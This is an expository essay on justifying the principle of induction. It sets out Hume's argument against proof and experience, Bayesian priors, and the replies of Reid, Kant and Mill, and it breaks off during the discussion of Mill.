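# Justifying the Principle of Induction: Intuition, Experience and Their Rivals

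## What the principle of induction says and what would justify it

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, an urn might be full of balls, each white or black, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball a hundred times, noting its colour and putting it back each time, and every ball drawn is white. Almost anyone would expect the next ball to be white, and would think this more reasonable after a hundred draws than after two. Yet the hundred draws don't rule out a black ball on the next one.

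People reason this way about nearly everything. They expect bread to nourish them because similar bread has before, and they expect the sun to rise because it has risen every day. Scientists do the same when they infer that a law that has held in every experiment holds everywhere. The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, makes such expectations reasonable. Its standard form comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1739 that neither proof nor experience can provide the answer.

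The urn case relies on the principle of induction, which is that if many As have been observed and all of them were B, it is probable, or reasonable to believe, that further As are B. Here A is "ball drawn from this urn" and B is "white". Bertrand Russell (1912) gave a more exact version in *The Problems of Philosophy*. The more often A has been found with B, and never without it, the more probable it is that the next A will be B, and with enough cases this probability comes as close to certainty as one likes. Russell made the same two claims about the general law that every A is B. The law is always less probable than the next case, since the next ball could be white even if a black one remained in the urn.

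"Probable" here means probable relative to the data. Russell's example is a man who has seen a great many white swans and concludes that all swans are probably white. His argument may have been perfectly sound given what he had seen, even though some swans are black. Someone who also knew how much colour varies within many animal species would have had different data and so a different probability.

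### The principle of induction and the uniformity of nature

Hume thought that anyone who reasons from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes his statement of this uniformity principle, that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". The uniformity principle has a different subject from the principle of induction, though the two are easy to confuse.

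The uniformity principle is a contingent claim about what happens in the world. It would be false if, for example, somebody swapped the balls overnight or gravity weakened. The principle of induction is about what observations, such as a hundred white draws, are evidence for. If the next ball is black, the expectation of a white one was false, but it may still have been reasonable, just as it was reasonable for a lottery winner to expect to lose.

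John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, separated the reasonableness of induction from its usefulness. He granted that induction would be useless in a universe where no detail ever repeated, just as addition would be useless in a universe that contained a single object, but he thought both "would remain reasonable". P. F. Strawson made a similar distinction in a 1952 book, which Hutcheson (1985) defends against its critics in *Vindicating Strawson*. For Strawson, it is a contingent statement about the universe that induction will go on succeeding, but a necessary truth that it is rational to fit the strength of one's belief to the strength of the evidence. If every regularity broke down tomorrow, the survivors would be right to expect more disorder because of the disorder they had already seen, and they would still be fitting belief to evidence.

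Strawson's example supports the principle of induction less than it may seem to, because "fit your belief to the evidence" is a much broader rule. A survivor who drew a hundred white balls in a row would also remember a great many patterns that had broken off, and those memories are part of the evidence too. Keynes himself allowed that people might discover something about the universe, perhaps by induction, that made induction no longer useful. So the difference in subject is clear enough, but it is disputed whether the principle of induction is true whatever nature does.

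Many writers slide between the uniformity of nature and the principle of induction, which is a claim about evidence. Russell does so within a chapter. He first asks whether there is any reason to believe in the uniformity of nature, which he defines as the belief that everything that happens is an instance of some general law without exceptions. A few pages later he is examining the principle of induction. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *The Problem of Induction*, asks how to justify inductive methods and replies that "the principle" has no deductive proof because it is contingent. This is plainly right about uniformity, but it is not at all clear that it is right about a claim concerning evidence.

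Part of the reason for the slide is logical. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, describes an urn from which every black ball drawn so far has tasted of licorice. It does not follow that the remaining black balls taste of licorice, but it would follow if we added the premise that any two balls of the same colour in this urn have the same flavour. The uniformity principle looks like a premise of this kind for the whole of nature, and so it looks like what inductive arguments are missing. But adding the premise turns the argument into a deduction, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Someone who claims only that the balls already tasted are good evidence about the rest is not claiming that the conclusion is guaranteed.

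Keynes's explanation was different. He thought people confuse the reasonable with the useful and the probable with the true. He repeats a story about Polish farmers who took up iron ploughshares, had a run of bad harvests, blamed the iron and went back to wood. Keynes thought the farmers used the same method of reasoning as science, and that it may have given their conclusion some real probability. Their reasoning looks like superstition mainly to people who already know the conclusion was false.

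The difference affects how much a justification has to establish. Anyone who claims that nature is uniform must establish something about times and places that nobody has observed, but we can show that a hundred white draws are good evidence for another white ball without knowing what colour the next ball will be.

### Some terms

In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if every ball in an urn is white and this ball came from the urn, then this ball is white. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that the conclusion of such an argument contains no information that was not already in the premises, even if only implicitly. An inductive argument is ampliative, which means that its conclusion goes beyond its premises. This makes induction useful, but it also allows the conclusion to be false when the premises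 are true.

Justification is empirical if it depends on sense experience and a priori if it does not. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* include the claims that all vixens are female and that all vixens are cunning. Anyone who understands the word "vixen" has enough reason to accept that vixens are female, but learning whether they are cunning requires observing them. People need experience to learn the word, but that experience is not their evidence that vixens are female.

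A priori justification need not amount to certainty. It seems a priori that taking one bean from a heap leaves a heap. But applying this claim repeatedly leads to a heap with no beans in it, so either the claim is not strictly true or something else that seemed just as obvious is wrong. Many philosophers conclude that one can have a priori justification for a falsehood, and can lose that justification when new considerations come in.

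The distinction between analytic and synthetic claims concerns what makes a claim true, while the distinction between a priori and empirical concerns what justifies someone in believing it. An analytic claim is true merely by logic or the meanings of its words. For example, "all vixens are female" becomes a truth of logic when "vixens" is replaced with "female foxes". "Grass is green" is synthetic. "No object can be red and green all over at the same time" is harder to classify, because no exchange of synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, yet nobody seems to need to inspect objects to know it. If people can know some synthetic claims a priori, the principle of induction might be one of them, and much of the argument about the principle depends on whether they can.

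In this literature, a person has an intuition when a claim seems true to them as they understand and consider it, without inference or observation. The claim about the beans seems true in this way. An instinct is only a disposition to believe. Russell's example is a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, until one day he wrings its neck. The chicken has the instinct, presumably with no thoughts about evidence. People have it too, and Russell insisted on separating the question of what causes such expectations from the question of whether there is any reasonable ground for them. If the principle of induction also seems true to people on reflection, they have an intuition as well, but someone could have the instinct without the intuition.

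Internalists and externalists disagree about whether what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. Suppose a person predicts that Fred will die soon because a line on Fred's palm is short. Suppose too that palm lines happen to correlate with length of life, though the person has no reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* uses this case to suggest that the prediction is still unjustified. Internalists can readily agree, because they hold that the justification must be accessible. The best-known externalist view is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Reliabilism also brings the two principles closer together again, since whether a process tends to yield true beliefs depends on how nature behaves.

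### Bayes' rule and prior probability

Probability theory gives an exact account of how evidence changes the standing of a hypothesis. The central formula goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose essay appeared in 1764, after his death:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. P(H) is the prior probability of H, the probability one gives it before taking E into account. The rule shows how to move from the prior to the new probability, but it does not supply the prior.

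In the urn case, one natural choice is to treat every proportion of white balls, from none to all, as equally likely before the first draw. After a hundred white draws, the probability that the next ball is white is then 101/102, or about 0.99, so this choice seems to give the principle of induction a numerical form.

In *The Ineffability of Induction*, David Builes imagines two books, each a complete description of a possible world. The two worlds match up to the present, but then one stays regular and the other becomes irregular. Everything anyone has observed fits both books equally well, so the observations cannot favour either. Anyone who thinks the regular world is more probable must therefore get that preference from their prior probabilities.

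The same holds for the urn. A run of 101 white balls and a run of a hundred white balls followed by a black one have the same first hundred draws. Treating all proportions as equally likely gives the all-white run a probability of 1/102 before anyone has drawn a ball, and the run ending in black 1/10,302. The 101 to 1 preference for white therefore existed before the first draw. Other priors give different odds, and some give no preference.

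### Where a chain of reasons can go

If the last hundred balls drawn were white, we might conclude that the next will probably be white too. The principle of induction is meant to explain why the earlier draws make this probable. On Russell's view, as Sankey explains in *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, beliefs reached by induction owe whatever justification they have to this principle, so the principle needs justification too.

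Not everyone accepts that last step. It rests on a demanding view of inference, which the entry on foundationalism spells out: to be justified in believing a conclusion on the basis of some evidence, one must be justified in believing both the evidence and that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. Critics object that the second requirement confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. A child may be justified in expecting the next ball to be white without having any views about evidence. Defenders point again to the palm reader, who seems to lack the belief that the evidence makes the conclusion probable, or at least any justification for it.

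If the principle does need a reason, that reason may need another, and so on. In *Infinitism*, Peter Klein describes three forms such a chain can take. It may circle back to an earlier reason, as when people trust samples from urns because such samples have been reliable, and trust that record because of the very principle they were asked to defend. It may go on forever, with a new reason behind each one. Or it may stop at something for which there is no further reason.

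All of these look bad at first sight. A claim can hardly support itself, nobody can work through an endless series of reasons, and an unsupported stopping point looks arbitrary. Yet each has had defenders. Coherentists deny that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next, and hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. Infinitists such as Klein accept the endless series and argue that it is harmless if a further reason is always available. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without depending on other beliefs. Theirs is the oldest of these positions, and Aristotle already held that some knowledge must be "independent of demonstration".

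Philosophers have proposed four bases for the principle of induction. Some appeal to intuition, arguing that the principle seems true to people who understand and consider it, and that this is itself a reason to accept it. Others appeal to experience, since inductive reasoning has a long record of success that might count in its favour. Reliabilists hold that inductive beliefs are justified if inductive reasoning does in fact lead mostly to truths, even if the people who reason this way cannot show that it does. The fourth proposal is that reliance on induction is a commitment people hold before they have any evidence. Some of its defenders speak of entitlement, a right to rely on a claim without having evidence or argument for it, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared the most basic commitments to the hinges on which enquiry turns.

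## 1739–1748: Hume's argument against proof and against experience

Hume came to induction through a question about causes. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a short section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he asked what leads people who see a flame to expect heat. He repeated his argument in a 1740 summary of the book and gave its best-known version in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He rarely used the word "induction", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had found a problem with induction.

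Hume started from the claim that nobody can work out what a thing will do just by examining it. Adam, newly created and with perfect powers of reason, could not have told from the clearness of water that it would drown him. Hume thought familiarity explains why people tend to think they could have predicted that one billiard ball would set another moving. As far as anyone could tell in advance by reason alone, both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back. So people learn what causes what from experience.

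But experience is of particular things at particular times. Someone who has eaten bread knows its colour, weight and texture, and that it nourished them, but they have never perceived what in it nourishes. They still expect the next similar loaf to nourish them. Hume pointed out that "this bread has nourished me" and "other bread like it will nourish me" are different claims. He was willing to grant that the second may justly be inferred from the first, but he wanted to see the chain of reasoning between them, if there was one.

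### The argument step by step

The numbered version below is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with Hume's remarks on intuition added. A demonstrative argument here is an a priori proof, like those in geometry. A probable argument reasons from experience about matters of fact, however strong or weak it is.

1. The inference from "all the bread I have eaten nourished me" to "the next loaf will nourish me" presupposes the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
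2. If the uniformity principle has a foundation in reason, then either it is intuitively certain, or there is a good demonstrative argument for it, or there is a good probable argument for it.
3. It is not intuitively certain.
4. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can conceive to be false.
5. Anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature, after which bread no longer nourishes.
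6. So there is no good demonstrative argument for the uniformity principle (from 4 and 5).
7. Every probable argument presupposes the uniformity principle.
8. No argument can support what it presupposes.
9. So there is no good probable argument for the uniformity principle (from 7 and 8).
10. So the uniformity principle has no foundation in reason (from 2, 3, 6 and 9).
11. If an inference presupposes something that has no foundation in reason, the inference has none either.
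12. So the inference to the next loaf has no foundation in reason (from 1, 10 and 11).

Many readers add a thirteenth step, that an inference with no foundation in reason is unjustified. Scholars disagree about whether Hume would have added it.

In *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, Millican (1996) proposes that "presupposes" here means that an inference can be well founded only if the claim it presupposes is. Someone who expects the next loaf to nourish them is treating the earlier loaves as evidence about it. If there is no good reason to treat them as evidence, there is no good reason for the expectation. On this reading, the uniformity principle is not a missing premise like the one about flavours in Salmon's urn. A premise strong enough to turn the bread inference into a deduction would have to be something like "unobserved cases resemble observed ones in every respect", which is false,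 as the first black swan showed. Several critics have accused Hume of overlooking this, but Millican replies that Hume knew good inductions sometimes fail.

Millican's reading makes the first step much more plausible, but it also changes what the step is about. "Past loaves are evidence about future loaves" is very nearly the principle of induction, whereas Hume's formulations are mostly about what nature does. The case against proof is much stronger against the claim about nature than against the principle of induction.

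### Why there is no proof

Hume argued that no proof can show that the course of nature will not change. He held that whatever we can clearly conceive involves no contradiction, and that no proof can rule out what involves no contradiction. We can clearly conceive of such changes, such as something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, or trees that flourish in December and decay in June.

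Hume claims that people can't use reason to infer the future from what they already know. This is compatible with there being valid arguments about the future, such as: bread has always nourished, all bread has the same effects whenever anyone eats it, and therefore the next loaf will nourish. As Millican points out, the second premise is already about future bread, and nobody can know it without some other way to infer the future from the past.

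### "It has always worked"

The obvious reply to Hume is that expecting the future to resemble the past has always worked. Suppose someone has eaten bread every day for thirty years. Each day they expected it to nourish them because it had done so before, and each time it did. They conclude from these eleven thousand or so correct expectations that today's will be correct too.

Everything before the word "so" is about the past, and Hume did not dispute it. The conclusion is about today's loaf, which nobody has eaten yet. To get from thirty years of breakfasts to this morning's, the bread eater has to suppose that an untested expectation will turn out like the tested ones. This is the uniformity principle again, applied to expectations instead of loaves, so the reply depends on the principle it was meant to support.

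Arguing from a track record is generally reasonable. If a barometer has been right for years, we have good reason to trust it tomorrow, and Hume would have agreed. But someone who consults the barometer's record takes for granted that records are evidence. Millican similarly says that an argument from the past similarity of causes and effects may be good in ordinary life and still be useless for establishing the uniformity principle.

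A longer or more varied record would not help. Hume granted any degree of past regularity, but said that this alone does not prove the regularity will continue. Concluding only that today's loaf will *probably* nourish does not help either, because the bread eater is still treating the record as evidence. One could add the premise that a constant connection between bread and nourishment in the past is a reason to expect it again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Barry Stroud's 1977 book on Hume, answers that any defence of this premise would beg the question. That seems right if the defence appeals to experience. But the premise is effectively the principle of induction, and someone who finds it evident without argument has not yet argued in a circle.

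People also argue that bread has nourished them, so it must have some hidden power to nourish, and the next loaf will have that power too. Hume granted for the sake of argument that there are such powers. But experience shows at most that particular loaves had the power when people ate them. People perceive only the colour and texture of the next loaf, and Hume asked why they should infer from these that it has the power. Someone might answer that the power and the appearance have always gone together, but that is another observation about the past, so Hume could ask his question again. He thought this could go on for ever.

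The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had already seen part of the difficulty. In a 1670 piece described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered why people are so sure that all fire burns when nobody has examined every fire. He thought they relied on the principle that like causes have like effects. If they had learned this principle by induction, they would need another principle to support it, and so on without end. Leibniz concluded that the principle must come from reason. Hume's case against proof is meant to rule out that answer, and his argument is so hard to escape because it combines this case with the one against experience.

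The uniformity principle is not a premise of the bread eater's argument, and in the 1950s some philosophers argued that this makes the argument's circularity harmless. Hume did not distinguish between using the principle as a premise and relying on it to draw the conclusion. He thought an argument fails if it takes for granted "the very point in question".

### Does the argument exclude an intuition of probability?

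In the *Enquiry*, Hume describes the truths that thought alone can discover as "intuitively or demonstratively certain". Intuition here means seeing at once that something is true, while demonstration reaches its conclusion through intermediate steps. In the *Treatise*, Hume goes more or less straight to arguments for uniformity, without considering whether the principle might need none. He does consider this in the *Enquiry*, where he says twice that the connection between the bread already eaten and the bread to come is not intuitive.

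Hume gives two reasons. First, the claims about past and future bread are different, so moving from one to the other is not a tautology. Second, nobody knows of any connection between the look of bread and its power to nourish. These are good reasons for denying that anyone can simply see, with certainty, that the next loaf will nourish.

People who find the principle of induction intuitive usually mean only that a long record of nourishing bread makes it *probable*, or reasonable to believe, that the next loaf will nourish. They can conceive of a poisonous loaf, as Hume could, but this is no objection to a claim about probability. Millican finds the same gap in Hume's treatment of arguments. Hume assumed that a priori reasoning must deliver certainty and that merely probable conclusions must come from experience. If there is a priori reasoning to probable conclusions, neither half of the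 dilemma applies to it.

Hume might reply that we can also conceive that the record of nourishing bread is no evidence about the next loaf. We can easily imagine people who ignore the record, or who expect the opposite of what it suggests. It is much less clear that we can imagine them being right to do so with no other information. Hume's examples of strange snow and winter blossom don't settle this, because they involve changes in nature, not in what counts as evidence.

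Another of Hume's arguments bears more directly on the weaker intuition. Eggs look alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same for that reason. People become confident only after many similar cases. Hume thought that if reason were responsible, it should reach the same conclusion from one case as from a hundred identical ones, just as a geometer can learn from a single circle what is true of all circles. The urn example suggests that he was wrong about what reasoning can do. If all proportions are equally likely at the start, the probability of another white ball is only 2/3 after one white draw, and mathematics alone shows that it rises with each further white draw.

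Hume could still ask what justifies the prior probabilities in this calculation. In the second half of his thesis, Millican examines attempts by writers from Bruno de Finetti to J. L. Mackie to answer Hume with a priori probability. He judges that they all fail, sees a little hope in one further method, and concludes that on the whole Hume appears to be vindicated. So Hume did not rule out an intuition that the conclusion is only probable, but his opponents still have to show that such an intuition exists and that it justifies anything.

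Hume admitted that his list of possible foundations might be incomplete. He answered by pointing to infants and animals. A child who has burned a hand in a candle flame will keep away from other candles, and if the reasoning that supports this is so difficult that philosophers can't find it, it can hardly be what moves the child. This is a good point about why children avoid candles, but it leaves open whether there is a good reason for avoiding them that the child doesn't have.

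### Custom or habit

If reason does not produce these expectations, something else must. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined an intelligent adult who arrives suddenly in the world. At first this person sees one event after another and can predict nothing. After they have seen flame and heat together many times, the sight of a flame makes them expect heat. They haven't discovered how flames produce heat or found an argument for expecting it, and they would go on expecting it even if someone convinced them that reasoning had no part in it.

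Hume called the principle at work custom or habit, meaning any tendency to repeat an act that arises from having done it before rather than from reasoning. Repeatedly seeing two objects together connects the ideas of them, so that when one appears the mind passes to the other. The mind also conceives the other more vividly and steadily than something merely imagined, and Hume held that belief consists in this vividness. He compared such belief to the love people feel for those who are kind to them, which no argument can produce or prevent. The theory explains why a thousand cases have an effect that one does not, since habits form through repetition.

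But people sometimes learn a cause from a single careful experiment, and nobody forms a habit from one case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume answered in the *Treatise* that such a person relies on a more general habit. They have had millions of experiences in which like objects in like circumstances produced like effects, so they expect the same of the objects in the single experiment. On this account, people believe in the uniformity of nature itself out of habit.

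None of this gives us a reason to think the next loaf will nourish. Habit explains the expectations of Russell's chicken just as well as those of a chemist. It also explains beliefs that nobody would defend, such as a gambler's trust in a coat worn on several winning nights. Karl Popper made a related point using Russell's example of a person whose mental habits do not follow the rules of induction. If the only support for these rules is that human minds follow them, we can call this person unusual, but we have no grounds for calling them irrational.

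Hume did say some things in custom's favour. He noted "a kind of pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and the course of our ideas, and thought an instinct safer than reason for something so necessary to survival, because reason is slow, absent in infancy and often mistaken. But people have observed this harmony only up to now. Anyone who offered it as evidence that custom will go on leading to true beliefs would be repeating the bread eater's argument. In the last section of the *Enquiry* Hume conceded that custom, like other instincts, may deceive us.

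### What did Hume think he had shown?

Hume's readers disagree about whether he was trying to explain inductive inferences or to assess them. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, calls the two camps descriptivist and normativist. Don Garrett and David Owen are leading descriptivists. For Garrett, "reason" in Hume is simply the faculty that produces arguments, and Hume's conclusion is the psychological claim that no argument causes people to move from observed to unobserved cases. Owen reads Hume as concluding that the mind doesn't make this move through a chain of connecting ideas. On both readings, Hume does not claim in the argument itself that the expectation about bread is unjustified.

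Much of Hume's language fits this view. The *Treatise* asks whether "reason" or the association of ideas makes us pass from flame to heat, and the *Enquiry* describes its project as a kind of mental geography. Owen adds that the descriptivist reading makes sense of Hume's solution, since custom can explain how we draw the inference but does not seem to explain what justifies it.

The normativists include Stroud and Millican, whose best evidence is how Hume treats bad arguments. A circular argument can cause a belief as easily as a sound one can, and people do say that induction has always worked. If Hume had only wanted to know what causes the belief in uniformity, he would have had no reason to dismiss this argument for being circular, but the *Enquiry* does so. It also denies that the uniformity principle is intuitive, which would be irrelevant if reason only produced arguments. Millican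 concedes that Garrett's reading fits the *Treatise* better. There Hume objects to the circular argument partly because nothing can be both the cause and the effect of the same thing.

Hume went on trusting induction and recommending it to others despite his argument against it. Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, argues that this was consistent. On his account, Hume showed that induction has no independent rational warrant, but rejected the assumption that people should rely only on methods that have one. A sceptic may want people to stop expecting bread to nourish them, but nobody can do that, and it would be fatal if they could. Hume concluded that if we can't give a satisfactory reason for believing that a stone will fall, we should be careful about making claims about the origin of worlds.

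Qu, in *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction*, goes further and argues that Hume thought custom does justify induction, though in a different way from reason. Qu relies on a sentence where Hume says that if argument does not lead the mind to this step, some other principle "of equal weight and authority" must. Custom could hardly have equal authority, Qu argues, if it caused the belief and did nothing to justify it. The sentence is weaker evidence than Qu suggests, because Hume goes on to say in it that this principle will keep its *influence* as long as human nature stays the same, which sounds like a claim about causes. Still, Qu is probably right that the two camps differ more in emphasis than in content. Descriptivists generally agree that Hume's finding has large consequences for justification, and normativists agree that he was also looking for a cause.

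The normativists seem to have the better case, at least for the *Enquiry*. But whatever Hume meant by the twelve steps, anyone can ask what justifies the expectation about the next loaf, and the steps raise difficulties for several natural answers.

### Where later philosophers disagree with the argument

Most later justifications of induction deny one step of Hume's argument. Philosophers who believe in synthetic a priori knowledge, as Immanuel Kant did, reject the fourth step because they think reason can establish some claims that can be denied without contradiction. Others, including Keynes, agree that there is no proof that the next loaf will nourish, but look for an a priori reason to think that it probably will. They deny that the second step lists all the options. Anyone who agrees with Russell that the principle of induction is evident in itself also denies this, since this is a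 claim about evidence and not an intuitive certainty that nature is uniform.

Philosophers who defend the bread eater's appeal to past success must reject the eighth step, at least in the sense in which such an argument presupposes its conclusion. A more recent group attacks the first step instead. They deny that a single uniformity principle underlies all inductive inferences, and think that particular facts about bread and people support the expectation about bread.

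Others, including reliabilists and entitlement theorists, accept all twelve steps but reject the thirteenth, because they don't think an expectation needs a supporting argument to be legitimate. Popper accepted that induction has no justification and tried to show that science can do without induction.

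## 1764–1870: Instinct, experience and assumption in Reid, Kant, Mill and Bain

Three of the replies that philosophers still give to Hume were available by 1870. Thomas Reid held that trust in induction is an original part of the human mind and needs no argument. John Stuart Mill held that experience supports the uniformity of nature after all, and Alexander Bain held that everyone has to assume uniformity without proof. Immanuel Kant also replied to Hume, arguing that nobody could experience events unless events had causes. Not all of them meant to answer an argument that induction is unjustified. Kant thought Hume's problem was about causes, and Mill didn't mention Hume when he asked what warrants induction. But we can still ask how well their answers do against that argument.

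### Reid's inductive principle

Reid, a Scottish minister who later taught philosophy at Aberdeen, argued in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*) that instinct makes people expect the laws of nature to stay the same. His example was the belief that the degree of cold that freezes water today will freeze it a year from now. He granted that everyone believes this as soon as they understand it. But he didn't think they get the belief by comparing ideas, since the idea of cold has no visible connection with the idea of water turning hard. Nor could they get it from experience, because nobody has experienced the future. Someone who believes in a wise creator might expect him to keep the laws of nature steady, since otherwise people could learn nothing from the past, but children expect fire to burn them long before they can reason about a creator.

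Reid called this instinct the inductive principle. When two things have gone together in the past, it leads people to expect the second when the first appears, and he thought all reasoning from experience depends on it. It sometimes leads to mistakes. A child who has burned a hand avoids fire, but the same child runs away from the surgeon who inoculated them, because they connect the pain with the surgeon rather than the incision. Reid thought it better for the child to make both inferences than neither.

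So far this is very close to Hume's account of custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hume calling such expectations "a species of natural instincts". Reid's main objection was to Hume's theory of what belief is. As Reid understood it, seeing the sun rise, remembering yesterday's sunrise, expecting tomorrow's and merely imagining one are all the same idea, with decreasing vividness. He asked how an idea could, by growing fainter, move from the present into the past, then jump to the future, and then stop being a belief at all. This is a good objection to Hume's theory of belief, but it doesn't address his argument about induction. Reid also thought that the expectation is unlimited in infancy and that experience gradually restrains it, whereas a habit should start weak and grow. The burned child seems to support Reid here, since one burn is enough to create the expectation.

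Reid and Hume's larger disagreement is about authority. Reid wrote that first principles are "of equal authority with the faculty of reason itself". If Qu is right, Hume thought something similar about custom, but he also conceded that custom may deceive us. Hume took the lack of an argument for induction to show how little reason can do. Reid thought nobody should have expected such an argument, because all reasoning has to start from something.

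In his later *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid allowed that the laws of nature may have exceptions nobody has observed, and that God may change them. He took as a first principle that what happens will *probably* be like what has happened in similar circumstances, but he agreed with Hume that this is not a necessary truth and lacks the intuitive evidence of a mathematical axiom. So Reid's inductive principle is a cautious version of the uniformity principle but not quite the principle of induction.

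Etchegaray, in *Reid on Our Mental Constitution*, quotes Reid's account of the principles of common sense as ones that people must take for granted in ordinary life "without being able to give a reason". Hume agreed that people can't help believing in induction, but that doesn't show that they are right. Reid's better argument is that induction deserves the same treatment as reason, as Derek Brookes explains in his introduction to the 1997 edition of Reid's *Inquiry*. Descartes had tried to show that our faculties are reliable by proving that a good God made them, but he had to use reasoning to give the proof. Any such proof has to trust reasoning before anyone has proved it reliable, and Reid saw no ground for refusing the same trust to our other faculties.

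This is a strong reply to a sceptic who rejects induction only because it has no proof, but it does much less to show that the inductive principle is true. A gambler's faith in a lucky coat has no proof either, so Reid needs a way to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reid quotes his appeal to "the consent of ages and nations, of the learned and unlearned", and he also pointed out that people rely on the principle before they can reason. Faith in the coat fails both tests, but the tests measure how widespread and deep a belief is. We could take that as a sign of truth if we had found that such beliefs are usually true, but this would be an induction. We could also do so if God had designed our minds to reach truths. Reid believed this, but he could not use it as a proof without repeating Descartes's mistake.

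### Kant on causes and experience

William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher of science, later complained that the Scottish philosophers only asserted that belief in causes is universal, while Kant at least tried to explain why it is necessary. Kant wrote that the memory of Hume had woken him from his "dogmatic slumber". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem he found in Hume was what entitles us to say that because one thing happens, another *must* happen. Kant agreed that experience cannot show this, only that one thing regularly follows another. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he answered that we can know a priori that everything that happens follows from something earlier according to a rule. He thought this claim was synthetic and a condition of having any experience of events.

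Kant compared looking over a house with watching a ship go downstream. In both cases a person has one impression after another. They could look at the roof before the door or the door before the roof, and they don't conclude that the house has changed. But they couldn't have seen the ship downstream first and upstream afterwards. Kant argued that to experience the ship's movement as an event, the person must think of this order as fixed, with the later state following from the earlier one by a rule. Without that thought they would have impressions but no experience of events. He concluded that people can't learn from experiencing events that each event follows from an earlier state by a rule, because they need that principle to experience events at all.

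One can doubt the step from a fixed order of impressions to a rule. Given that the ship went downstream, the person had to see it upstream first, but it doesn't obviously follow that the ship had to go downstream. Even if the argument works, and Hume was wrong to think reason can't establish anything that we can deny without contradiction, it doesn't tell us which of the regularities we have observed will continue. If the next loaf makes someone ill, the illness will also have a cause, perhaps a fungus in the rye, and will follow from it by a rule. The loaves people have eaten so far fit the rule that bread nourishes and the rule that bread nourishes unless it contains the fungus equally well. The principle that every event has a cause is compatible with both rules, and with many others that nobody has thought of.

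Kant distinguished strict universality, which allows no exceptions, from the "comparative universality" of claims we reach by induction, which hold only as far as anyone has yet seen. His example of the first was "All matter is extended", and his example of the second was "all matter has weight". In his lectures on logic he called induction indispensable, while admitting that it often leads to error. His reply to Hume therefore defends causation in general, but does little to justify our expectation that the next loaf of bread will nourish us.

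The causal principle would still be useful to someone looking for particular causes. If we know that an illness has some cause and that there are only a few candidates, we can try to eliminate all but one. Mill worked out how to do this, but he gave a very different account of how we know there is a cause to find.

### Mill's widest induction

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill was the first to write of "the problem of Induction". In his *System of Logic* (1843), he used the phrase for the question of why a single case is sometimes enough to establish a general law, while at other times thousands of cases count for very little. Reid had given an example of the first kind. Once somebody had found that mercury freezes solid at a certain degree of cold, people had good reason to think it always would. Mill's example of the second kind was that Europeans saw only white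 swans for fifty centuries and wrongly concluded that all swans are white.

Mill's explanation was that a good experiment eliminates other possibilities. Suppose a baker makes two batches of dough that are alike except that one contains yeast, and only that one rises. Mill's method of difference identifies the yeast as the cause, or an indispensable part of it. The baker may need only one trial. But the inference assumes that the rising has a cause, that the same cause always has the same effect, and that there are not too many possible causes. So the single experiment convinces only someone who already has reason to believe that nature is regular.

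Mill stated this belief as the claim that whatever is true in one case is true "in all cases of a certain description", and added that the only difficulty is to find what description. He called it the fundamental principle of induction, and thought that with it as a premise we could turn every induction into a deduction. But he held that the principle was itself "a generalization from experience". People learned that fire burns and water drowns without any theory about nature as a whole, and the success of many such inductions then became evidence that nature is uniform. This makes uniformity the widest induction of all, since the evidence for every other law is also evidence for it.

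Mill had a sensible test for inductions that simply count cases, which is that we should have reason to believe we would have come across any exceptions. The induction about swans failed this test, because Europeans could easily miss a black bird that lived on the other side of the world. The most general claim rests on the same method but does better, because they could hardly have missed a general breakdown of causes and effects at home. This is a reason to think that there have been no such breakdowns where people have looked, but not yet a reason to think that there will be none in the future.

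Mill knew the standard objection that induction cannot establish the uniformity of nature because every induction assumes it. The first of his two replies was that, although nobody has yet observed the future, "we have had abundant experience of what was future". This is true, but all of that experience is now past, so the reply, like the bread eater's argument, still infers the future from the past.

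Mill's second reply, in a book on the philosopher William Hamilton (1865), is much better. He denied that people have to know that nature is uniform before they can make narrower inductions. On his account, the expectation that fire will burn has some credibility of its own, and so do the expectations about water and bread. Together they support uniformity, which then makes each of them more credible than it was alone. Reid had compared probable evidence to a rope of many thin filaments, which together can hold a weight that no single filament could, and Mill's inductions support uniformity in much the same way. This is not premise-circular, because uniformity is not a premise of the first inductions.

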